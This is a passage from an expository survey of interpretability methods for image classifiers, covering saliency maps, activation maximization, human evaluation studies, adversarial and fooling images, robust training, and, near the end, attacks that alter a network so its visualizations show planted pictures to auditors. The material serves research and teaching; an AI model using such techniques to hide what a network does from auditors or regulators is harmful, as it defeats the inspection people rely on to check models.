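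Researchers can also design a method to pass the randomization test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces a method that computes maps for all classes and makes them compete for each pixel, which removes the less relevant pixels. In VGG-19, the map went almost blank when only the final layer was randomized. A blank map is a sensible result for a network with a meaningless output, but it doesn't show that the method highlights the right pixels when the network works.

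### Finding faults with the maps

The tests are most informative about faults in a network's later layers. People often reuse the convolutional layers of an existing network and train only a new final layer, as Zeiler and Fergus did for Caltech-101. The results of Sixt and colleagues imply that if the new layer were trained on wrong labels, guided backpropagation and deconvnet images would look almost the same as with correct labels, so an engineer could look through hundreds of them without noticing the fault.

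Yona and Greenfeld's experiments suggest, however, that guided backpropagation could reveal a fault in the features themselves, such as a network having learned to respond to the baboon when it should respond to the espresso. They therefore dispute the view that guided backpropagation is less suitable for debugging than the plain gradient. They attribute that view to both the 2018 paper and a 2020 follow-up, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*.

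Whether a map shows a fault in the network and whether people notice it are separate questions. In the trust study by Selvaraju and colleagues, workers who saw guided backpropagation images favoured the more accurate network. But if that network's final layers had been damaged, the images would have shown little sign of it.

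## Images synthesized to maximize a class score

Activation maximization starts from noise or a blank image and adjusts the pixels step by step until a chosen unit or class score becomes large. It doesn't need a photograph, unlike guided backpropagation, whose images take much of their detail from the input photograph. Researchers hoped the synthesized image would show what the network responds to in general.

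### The method of 2009

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method. For a unit with activation h, they looked for

x* = the image x that maximizes h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the length, or norm, of the image and ρ is the average norm over the dataset. The constraint is necessary because raising the contrast of a good pattern usually raises the activation, so without a limit the pixel values could grow forever.

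In the first layer, the input to a unit is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the image of norm ρ that maximizes this sum is the unit's own filter, rescaled to that norm. For a filter (3, 4) and ρ = 10, that image is (6, 8), which gives a sum of 50. Deeper units have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels, then repeatedly computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, took a small step in that direction and rescaled the image to norm ρ. They stopped when the activation hardly rose any more.

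Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs careful initialization and doesn't reveal a unit's invariances. The 2009 results of Erhan and colleagues only partly support the first objection. They tried nine random starting images per unit, and most led to roughly the same pattern. But their networks were not convolutional and had learned from small images, either handwritten digits or 12 by 12 pixel patches of photographs. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the ascent no longer settled on a single pattern. AlexNet's input has more than 100 times as many pixels as one of these larger patches, so the starting image probably matters more there.

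The stronger objection is that a single image cannot show a unit's invariances. A unit might respond equally well to a dog's face turned left or right, but the image would show only one of them. The web page *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* addresses this by computing the directions in which the best image can change with little effect on the unit's response, and displaying them beside the image. A simpler remedy is to run the gradient ascent from several random starts and compare the results.

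### Pictures of a class

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied activation maximization to a convnet trained on ImageNet. Because the network was trained with labels, its final layer had one unit for each class, which made it easy to choose a unit. Earlier researchers had used the method on a network trained without labels, and they needed a separate labelled collection to find the unit for the class they wanted.

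For a class c, Simonyan and colleagues looked for an image I that maximizes

S(c) − λ‖I‖²

where S(c) is the class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. The network's weights stay fixed, and each step changes only the image:

I ← I + η × (∂S(c)/∂I − 2λI)

where η is the step size. The first term in the brackets raises the score, and the second pulls every pixel value towards zero. The ascent starts from an image of zeros. The network had learned from photographs with the average training image subtracted, so zeros stand for that average, and Simonyan and colleagues added it back to the final result.

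The gradient of the probability shows why they used the score instead:

∂P(c)/∂I = P(c) × (∂S(c)/∂I − Σₖ P(k) × ∂S(k)/∂I)

The gradient of the probability P(c) includes a sum that subtracts the gradients of the competing classes, so ascent on the probability of "dog" also removes whatever looks like a cat. The gradient also approaches zero as P(c) approaches 1, so the ascent almost stops once the network is confident, even if the image shows little of the object. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, and the resulting images were less visually distinct.

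Images synthesized to maximize a class score contain recognizable parts of the object, but the parts overlap and repeat, and the colours are odd. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes such images as copies of common motifs without global structure. The repetition probably comes from using the same filters at every position. A second head elsewhere in the image can raise the score again, and the formula does not penalize the duplicate.

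### Why the ascent produces noise

Without any penalty, gradient ascent tends to fill the image with high-frequency patterns. The network confidently classifies some of these images even though they don't resemble anything.

Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that gradient ascent changes fine patterns more than broad ones because natural images contain much less contrast in fine patterns. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge filters tuned to the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five tuned to the finest averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that draws equally on both kinds therefore needs weights about 17 times as large for the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the same weights, so each step of the ascent changes the fine patterns much more.

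Max pooling may add to the effect, since Muzellec and colleagues found that it puts fine detail into the gradient.

### The four regularizers of 2015

An image prior counteracts these effects by keeping the image close to the statistics of photographs. The penalty on the squared norm is a weak one, because it limits contrast but doesn't consider how neighbouring pixels relate. Yosinski and colleagues added three more. They wrote each prior as an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular after every step:

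x ← r(x + η × ∂a/∂x)

where a is the activation of the chosen unit. The four operations are:

- **Decay.** Multiply every pixel value by (1 − θ), where θ is a small number. This has practically the same effect as the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues, whose update multiplies the image by (1 − 2ηλ).
- **Blur.** Apply a Gaussian blur, which suppresses fine patterns. Blurring is slow, so the program does it only every few steps. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which Mahendran and Vedaldi used to invert representations, has a similar effect.
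- **Clip pixels with a small norm.** Compute the norm of each pixel's red, green and blue values, and set the pixels with the smallest norms to zero. This removes faint patterns from areas that the unit doesn't need.
- **Clip pixels with a small contribution.** Estimate how much each pixel matters to the activation, and set those that matter least to zero.

Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take a separate forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels in a 227 by 227 image, so Yosinski and colleagues approximated the contributions with one gradient, as |Σ x × ∂a/∂x|, summed over the pixel's three colour channels.

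The operations work better together than alone, but too much of any one can spoil the image. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complement each other:

| Typical result | Decay per step | Blur | Smallest norms set to zero | Smallest contributions set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few important regions | none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | 50% of pixels | none |
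| Fine patterns | 30% | none | 20% of pixels | none |
| Broad patterns | 0.01% | width 1, every 4 steps | none | none |
| Only the most influential pixels | none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | none | 90% of pixels |

They considered the third combination the best and used it for most of the published images. It is little more than a blur.

Yosinski and colleagues report that a viewer can guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the settings by looking at the results, and people who know what a gorilla looks like will tend to keep settings that produce a recognizable one. The researchers also selected which class images to publish.

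The size of the structures in the images is better evidence that the images reflect the network. The images for beetles, for instance, contain structures more than 100 pixels across. A narrow blur only relates nearby pixels, so the arrangement of a beetle's parts must come from the classifier. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that a classifier learns more about an object than the minimum it needs to tell classes apart, and that earlier priors had been too weak to show this.

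DeepDream, a Google program from the same year, used the same kind of ascent to exaggerate whatever a network detected in an existing photograph.

### Generator networks

If weak priors were the problem, a prior learned from photographs might do better. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used an image generator, a second neural network that turns a list of numbers, the code, into a realistic picture. The ascent changes the code z instead of the pixels, looking for

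z* = the code z that maximizes a(G(z))

where G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from z. Backpropagation carries the signal from the chosen unit through the classifier to the picture, and then on through the generator to the code. The search can only reach pictures that the generator is able to make, so noise and stray fragments mostly disappear.

Images made with a generator look far more natural, but it is harder to infer from them what the classifier has learned. Most of the methods in this section maximize a(x) − λR(x), where a(x) is the unit's activation and R is large for unnatural images. As λ grows, the solution approaches the image that minimizes R, regardless of the unit. With a penalty on the squared norm, that image is blank, so it is obvious when the prior is too strong. A generator that dominates the result still produces a plausible photograph. If a classifier recognizes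 dogs only by their fur and ears, the generator may add the legs, and a viewer would have no way to tell that the classifier does not use them.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, avoided generators for this reason. Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of each frequency in the image's Fourier transform at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases by gradient ascent.

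MACO strengthens its prior by cropping the image at random and adding noise during the ascent, so that the result doesn't depend on a few exact pixel values. In a test on a vision transformer, leaving out both steps raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class.

More recent methods rely more heavily on photographs. To visualize a class, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts the image until the activations inside the network have the same distribution as those for real photographs of that class. It does this instead of maximizing the activation. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's images from a ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. Much of the improvement over MACO may come from VITAL's use of class photographs rather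 than from showing more accurately what the network has learned.

Other methods now search for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, produce an image that activates the unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) favors such learned priors and notes that hand-designed priors, too, can introduce biases.

### Do the images help people predict a unit's response?

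A simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to find the photographs that activate it most, as Zeiler and Fergus did. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) gives several reasons to synthesize images instead. The dataset may not contain the images that would activate a unit most strongly, and the top nine photographs may show only one of several things it responds to. Researchers also have more control over what a synthesized image contains.

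Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether natural or synthesized images better help people understand a network's activations. They used GoogLeNet and the most popular synthesis method of the time, published by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017. This method represents the image as a sum of waves, favours broad patterns, and randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image during gradient ascent.

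In each trial, participants saw synthetic or natural reference images for one feature map. In most conditions, some of these images activated the map strongly and others weakly. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme of the map's activations, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Participants | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
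|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, first experiment | 10 | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating, second experiment | 23 | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
| One strongly activating, second experiment | 23 | 64% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

Participants with no reference images performed close to chance, so the synthetic images helped. But photographs helped more, and participants who saw them were more confident and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Experts did no better than lay people. Feature maps that Olah's team had picked as easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not significant.

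The comparison favours photographs in one respect, because the participants had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how units respond to natural images, which is a fair answer for most uses. The comparison doesn't show whether synthetic images are better for predicting responses to unusual inputs.

The absolute scores are probably too high. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with photographs, but replaced the strongly activating references with ones from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out the photograph that looked like the weakly activating references. This strategy can't explain all of the advantage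 of photographs in the 2020 study, because photographs also did better when participants saw a single strongly activating image.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Synthetic images should be better than photographs for separating what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the dogs' faces, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. A synthetic image could show just the eye.

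Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with occlusion in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The researchers divided 250 crowd workers equally among five conditions.

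Workers were right 67% of the time with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and synthetic images all gave 66% or 67%, so synthetic images did not have the expected advantage. Ignoring the unit and simply choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gave 63%. The task may have been too hard to reveal small differences, since even the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the workers.

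Fel and colleagues ran a similar test with 174 participants on the class scores of VGG, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Images from Olah's method did not help significantly more than no images, but MACO's helped significantly more than Olah's. A better prior can make synthetic images more useful, but the study did not include photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help as much as photographs, which Borowski and colleagues found more helpful than synthetic images.

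The gap also appears in networks other than GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task from 2020 to collect more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped more than synthetic images in every network where they tested both. They made no synthetic images for vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound. Training a ResNet-50 to resist small adversarial changes to its input made its synthetic images clearly more helpful, though still less helpful than photographs.

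### How the network processes a synthetic image

One reason for these modest results may be that a network processes synthetic images differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used Olah's method to make images that maximize GoogLeNet's class scores, then compared the activations these images caused in each layer with those caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic image resembled those for photographs of its own class only about as much as the activations for photographs of different classes resembled each other. The similarity rose only in the last third.

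Finding the input that maximizes a unit's response also doesn't establish how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose one unit responds to an input x between 0 and 1 with the value x, and another with x⁹. Both reach their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so activation maximization gives the same result for both. But at x = 0.8, the first responds with 0.8 and the second with 0.13. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest responses and the inputs that produce them can't guarantee better predictions for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint of those two responses.

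The theorem covers the worst case, and trained units may behave much more regularly than that. Participants in the 2020 study predicted responses with accuracy well above chance. But they had to distinguish photographs from opposite extremes of a unit's range, where knowing the maximum helps most. The theorem gives reason to expect less success with photographs between those extremes.

### Tests of the newest methods

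Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well synthetic images matched a class name or a set of photographs, and to describe class images in their own words. VITAL's images received better ratings than those of earlier methods, and people's descriptions of them were closer to the true class. An image can do well on these measures by looking like the class, even if the network responds to something else, such as the background. The researchers also report that VITAL did best in a test where people chose between options.

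In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues asked people to click where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph. The features were combinations of neurons in six vision transformers, rather than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Participants saw a MACO image alongside nine photographs and heat maps of where the feature responded in them. They did well above chance for every network, but the study can't show how much the synthetic image helped.

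## Adversarial examples and fooling images

Deconvnet pictures and synthesized images suggest that a convnet recognizes dogs by their faces and fur, but this cannot be the whole explanation. By the end of 2014, researchers had found images with neither that a convnet labels "dog", and changes too small to see that remove the label from a photograph of a dog.

### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a network mislabels it. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper whose authors include Fergus and Erhan, and which also reports that random combinations of units are as easy to interpret as single units. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network assign l to x + r, with every pixel value staying between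 0 and 1. An exact search is impractical, so they minimized

c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pushes the network towards the wrong label, and c sets the balance.

The search succeeded for every image they tried. They made AlexNet label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" with an average change of 0.0065 per pixel value, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On MNIST, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

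The altered images also fooled networks that had not been used to create them, so the weakness is not just an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two small networks on separate halves of MNIST. Images altered to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes by about half, the rates rose to 43% and 2.7%.

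"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also calculates upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and multiplied together across all layers they allow a change to grow almost 800,000 times. Limits this large cannot rule out instability, but they do not prove it.

### Many tiny changes in the same direction

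Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" scattered densely among normal images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler explanation, which starts with a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. A change η raises the score by w · η. If no pixel value may change by more than ε, the best choice is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and lower every value with a negative weight by ε:

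η = ε × sign(w), which raises the score by ε × m × n

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of their weights. The change to each pixel value stays the same size however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n.

An image of AlexNet's size has 150,528 values. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and ε is 0.007. The change to each value then adds 0.00007 to the score, and together the changes add 10.5. After softmax, this multiplies the odds of the class against an unaffected rival by more than 30,000. If the changes had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.03.

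A deep network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks are close enough for the same trick to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss J for the correct label y:

η = ε × sign(∂J(x, y)/∂x)

The fast gradient sign method needs one backward pass instead of a long search. With a perturbation size ε of 0.007, equivalent to the smallest brightness step in an image file, it changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. On MNIST, with a much larger ε of 0.25, it caused error rates of 89.4% in a deep network and 99.9% in a single-layer classifier. The single-layer result is good evidence that adversarial examples do not require depth or nonlinearity.

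The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Different networks trained on similar data learn roughly similar weights, so a direction that fools one will often fool another. The account fits the details of deep networks less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses more of the network's linear pieces than a path in a random direction does, and concludes that this contradicts the linear account. That conclusion seems too strong, because a path can cross many pieces that mostly slope the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues had already plotted the class scores along such a path for one digit and found them piecewise linear. The wrong label was stable over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets.

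### The same gradient as a saliency map

The fast gradient sign method uses practically the same calculation as a saliency map. It starts from the loss instead of the class score, so it also takes the competing classes into account, but the backward pass to the pixels is identical. The method then uses only the sign of each derivative, whereas Simonyan and colleagues used only its size.

The faint parts of a saliency map also contribute to the attack's effect. For small changes, the effect on a class score is at most ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives over all pixels. Suppose an object covers 10% of a photograph and its pixels are five times as salient as the rest. The map will show a bright object on a dark background, but the background accounts for 64% of the sum, or 90 parts out of 90 + 50. A map can therefore locate the most sensitive pixels correctly and still give a poor idea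 of what could change the label.

### Images of nothing, labelled with confidence

A change too small for people to see can stop a network from labeling a picture of a dog "dog", and a network can also give that label to an image with no dog in it. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced fooling images, which people can't recognize but a network classifies with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm that stores, for each class, the image the network has placed in that class with the highest confidence so far. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored image, alters it at random, and replaces the stored image of any class for which the altered one scores higher.

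One version of the algorithm altered pixels independently and produced images like television static. The other altered a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeated patterns. The researchers tested LeNet, the older network for handwritten digits, and a close copy of AlexNet.

| Network | Kind of image | Generations | Median confidence |
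|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was much harder to fool with static, but for 45 classes the algorithm still found static that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence.

The patterns often contain features of the class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements usually lowered the network's confidence a little, so the repetition is partly due to what the network responds to and not only to the algorithm that generated the images. The images synthesized by Simonyan and colleagues had also contained repeated heads and ears.

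Nguyen and colleagues also repeated that earlier gradient ascent, but maximized the class probability and continued until it reached 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. Adding a penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognize and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

Many fooling images transferred between networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64% of the images evolved for one of them, although both were at least 99% confident for only 6% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to about 19%, compared with 0.1% by chance.

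To make AlexNet harder to fool, the researchers added 9,000 fooling images to ImageNet as a 1,001st class, retrained the network, and evolved new patterns against it. The median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. With LeNet, 15 rounds of retraining made no difference. The retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 patterns from a public website into the new class, although people had bred those patterns to look like recognizable things. It had apparently learned to detect the style of the pattern-making program rather than the absence of an object.

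### What the visualizations leave out

One way to reconcile these results with the visualizations is that the pictures show features that are sufficient for a label, not the network's whole decision rule. If a synthesized image of fur and a face gets a high score for "dog", other images could too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a classifier only has to tell its classes apart. It doesn't have to judge whether an image looks like a photograph, so the region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond any real example. For example, red stitching on white is enough for "baseball" if none of the other 999 classes has it.

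This may also explain why the algorithm had trouble with dogs and cats. ImageNet has so many breeds that an image needs something more specific than fur to stand out as one of them. (The researchers suggest, as an alternative, that the network was less overfitted there because it had seen more dogs and cats.)

Fooling images work because they contain features that are sufficient for the network to assign a class, but this doesn't explain why the network classifies slightly altered photographs of other objects as ostriches. An altered photograph of a dog still contains the dog's face and fur, so something else in the image must outweigh those features when the network labels it an ostrich.

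Image priors suppress fine, noisy patterns, so if the network responds to those patterns, the priors hide part of what it responds to. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly attributed the elaborate structure of the evolved images to the search method. On CIFAR-10, they started from random noise, took one small step along the gradient, and got a convnet to assign the class they wanted with at least 50% confidence about three times out of four. They acknowledged that this might be harder on ImageNet, and AlexNet's resistance to static suggests that it is.

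Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, went further and argued that the invisible patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image:

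average of [the smallest value of y × f(x + δ) over all allowed changes δ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary images but not adversarially perturbed ones. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

Their main experiment trained a network on images that look mislabelled. They invisibly altered each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set until an existing network classified it as something else, then gave it that label. A photograph of a dog, for instance, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

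| Training data | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The lowest figure, 43.7%, is the most informative. In that version every dog was labeled as, say, a cat, so a network that learned from the visible animals would call dogs cats and do worse than guessing on the test. The 43.7% must come mainly from the invisible changes, so those changes carry information about what cats look like to a network.

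Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, however, that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the non-robust features are useful in their own right, since the 2019 experiments extracted them from networks trained with labels.

Still, the experiment gives some support to the simplest explanation for noisy saliency maps, which is that the network depends on scattered pixels. If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, a picture of what it uses can't be both complete and easy to understand. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the only way to get both is to train the network differently.

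### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds altered images to the training data and keeps updating them as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on normal images and the loss on images altered by their method. On MNIST, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%, so the direction of the changes matters.

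The trained filters also became easier to interpret, and later researchers found the same for gradients. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) shows that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found recognizable gradients in networks made robust by another method, randomized smoothing (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, 2019). The reverse also seems to hold, since Ganz, Kawar and Elad found that training networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people made the networks more robust (*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, 2022).

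A calculation based on a model by Ilyas and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose an image has two features. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a variance of 0.01. The features are equally informative because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The gradient therefore depends mostly on the second feature, which an adversary can reverse with a change of 0.2.

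In the model, robust training has the same effect as treating both features as noisier than they are. For one adversary strength, the variances become about 1.2 and 0.14, and the weights 0.84 and 0.73. The gradient then points much more directly from one class towards the other, so following it changes what a person would see.

According to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), gradients are most recognizable at an intermediate level of robustness, and excessive robustness reduces both their clarity and the network's accuracy. A clear picture from a robust network is evidence only about that network, because an ordinary network with the same architecture may use different features.

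### Robustness in 2026

Robust networks have improved, but they are still far from reliable. Bunzel (2026) reviews 186 of them in *VanillaBench*. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of normal images correctly and 75.3% under attack, when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 steps. For ImageNet, the robust networks are on average 8.5 points less accurate on normal photographs than ordinary networks with the same architecture. One of the strongest, a vision transformer called Swin-L, scores 79.7% on normal photographs and 62.3% when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 4 steps.

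The largest commercial models have the same weakness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), slightly altered pictures led Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 to describe the wrong object.

A network can be robust to small changes in an image and still classify images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. They made 1,008 of these pictures with four classifiers and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for each picture. Each classifier agreed with people 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to target it, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

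The first figure shows only that none of the four classifiers was clearly closer to people than the rest. The two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with any given choice, and the average over all four had to be 50%. A better test comes from 17 other robust networks that had no role in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people noticeably more often.

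### Attacks on the pictures themselves

An attacker can also change the explanation of a classification without changing the label. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, started with 512 ImageNet photographs that a small convnet had classified correctly. They altered each one in 300 small steps, chosen to change its saliency map as much as possible, and kept only results that the network still gave the original label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the attack moved the focus of the map from the truck to a cloud above it. The attack also worked on DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though integrated gradients was the most robust.

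The attack works because the gradient depends on the image. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the class score, a small change δ in the image changes the gradient by about H × δ. In a high-dimensional image, many tiny changes can also add up to a large change in the gradient, and the direction that most affects the map is usually not the one that most affects the label. The panda misclassified as a "busby" showed the opposite failure, in which the label changed but the guided backpropagation image stayed almost the same.

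Random changes of up to 8 brightness steps replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 most salient pixels but did not substantially alter the overall shape of the saliency map. The exact ranking of pixels is therefore unreliable even without an attacker, though their general location is more dependable.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between the two maps to the network rather than the saliency method. Each map correctly shows the gradient at its own image, but the network behaves differently at the two nearly identical images. A doctor who uses such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could still be misled.

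Synthesized images are open to a different attack, in which someone alters the network. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a doughnut under activation maximization. Let F be the activation of the network's feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. A small added classifier E outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and k is a number larger than any activation. The new unit's activation is in effect

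A = ReLU(D − k × E) + ReLU(F − k × (1 − E))

The first term is zero for a photograph, so A equals F, and the second term is zero for a synthetic image, so A equals D. Gradient ascent starts from noise, which E classifies as synthetic, so the ascent only strengthens the doughnut. The researchers applied this method to the whole final layer of GoogLeNet and could make the units display anything, including the Mona Lisa, while accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

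They also found a method that needs no added classifier. Synthetic images usually cause much stronger activations than photographs, so they added filters to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero until the activation exceeds any seen in photographs. All 512 units of one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change. As with the smiley face that Viering and colleagues planted in Grad-CAM, the risk is mainly to auditors and regulators who check other people's networks.

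Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes don't determine its other responses, and this holds even for some very simple functions. For example, two units with inputs between 0 and 1 could compute 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). But at (1, 0) the first unit gives 0.9 and the second 0.1, so a viewer can't tell from pictures of the extremes whether a new input is near the top or the bottom of a unit's range.

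For linear units, this result depends on limiting each input separately. If the norm is limited instead, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, the best input is the unit's own filter, which would distinguish the two immediately, but no equally simple test exists for deep units. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesized images to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and always with other evidence, such as the photographs that activate a unit most.

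## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

Representation inversion tries to recover a photograph from its code, meaning all of a layer's activations for that photograph, instead of explaining a single unit or class score. Later layers can't distinguish two photographs that have the same code. The recovered details therefore show what the layer has kept, and details that blur or vary between reconstructions suggest what it has discarded.

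### Inverting hand-designed features

Researchers first tried to reconstruct images from the hand-designed features used before AlexNet. One of these, HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), records the strength of edges in each direction for every small cell of an image. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012) reports that gradient descent on the pixels gave poor results, probably because HOG is sensitive to noise and the search gets stuck.

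The same group's HOGgles method of 2013 learns small image pieces paired with their HOG features. To invert a set of features, it describes them as a weighted sum of the HOG pieces, then adds up the matching image pieces with the same weights. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues used an extended version to examine a detector that had mistaken a patch of sea water for a car. The inverted features looked like a car, which led them to conclude that the fault lay in HOG, so more training data or a better classifier would probably not correct the error.

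### Searching for an image with the same code

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied inversion to convnets. Let Φ(x) be a layer's activations for an image x, and Φ₀ its activations for the photograph. Starting from random noise, gradient descent looks for the x that minimizes

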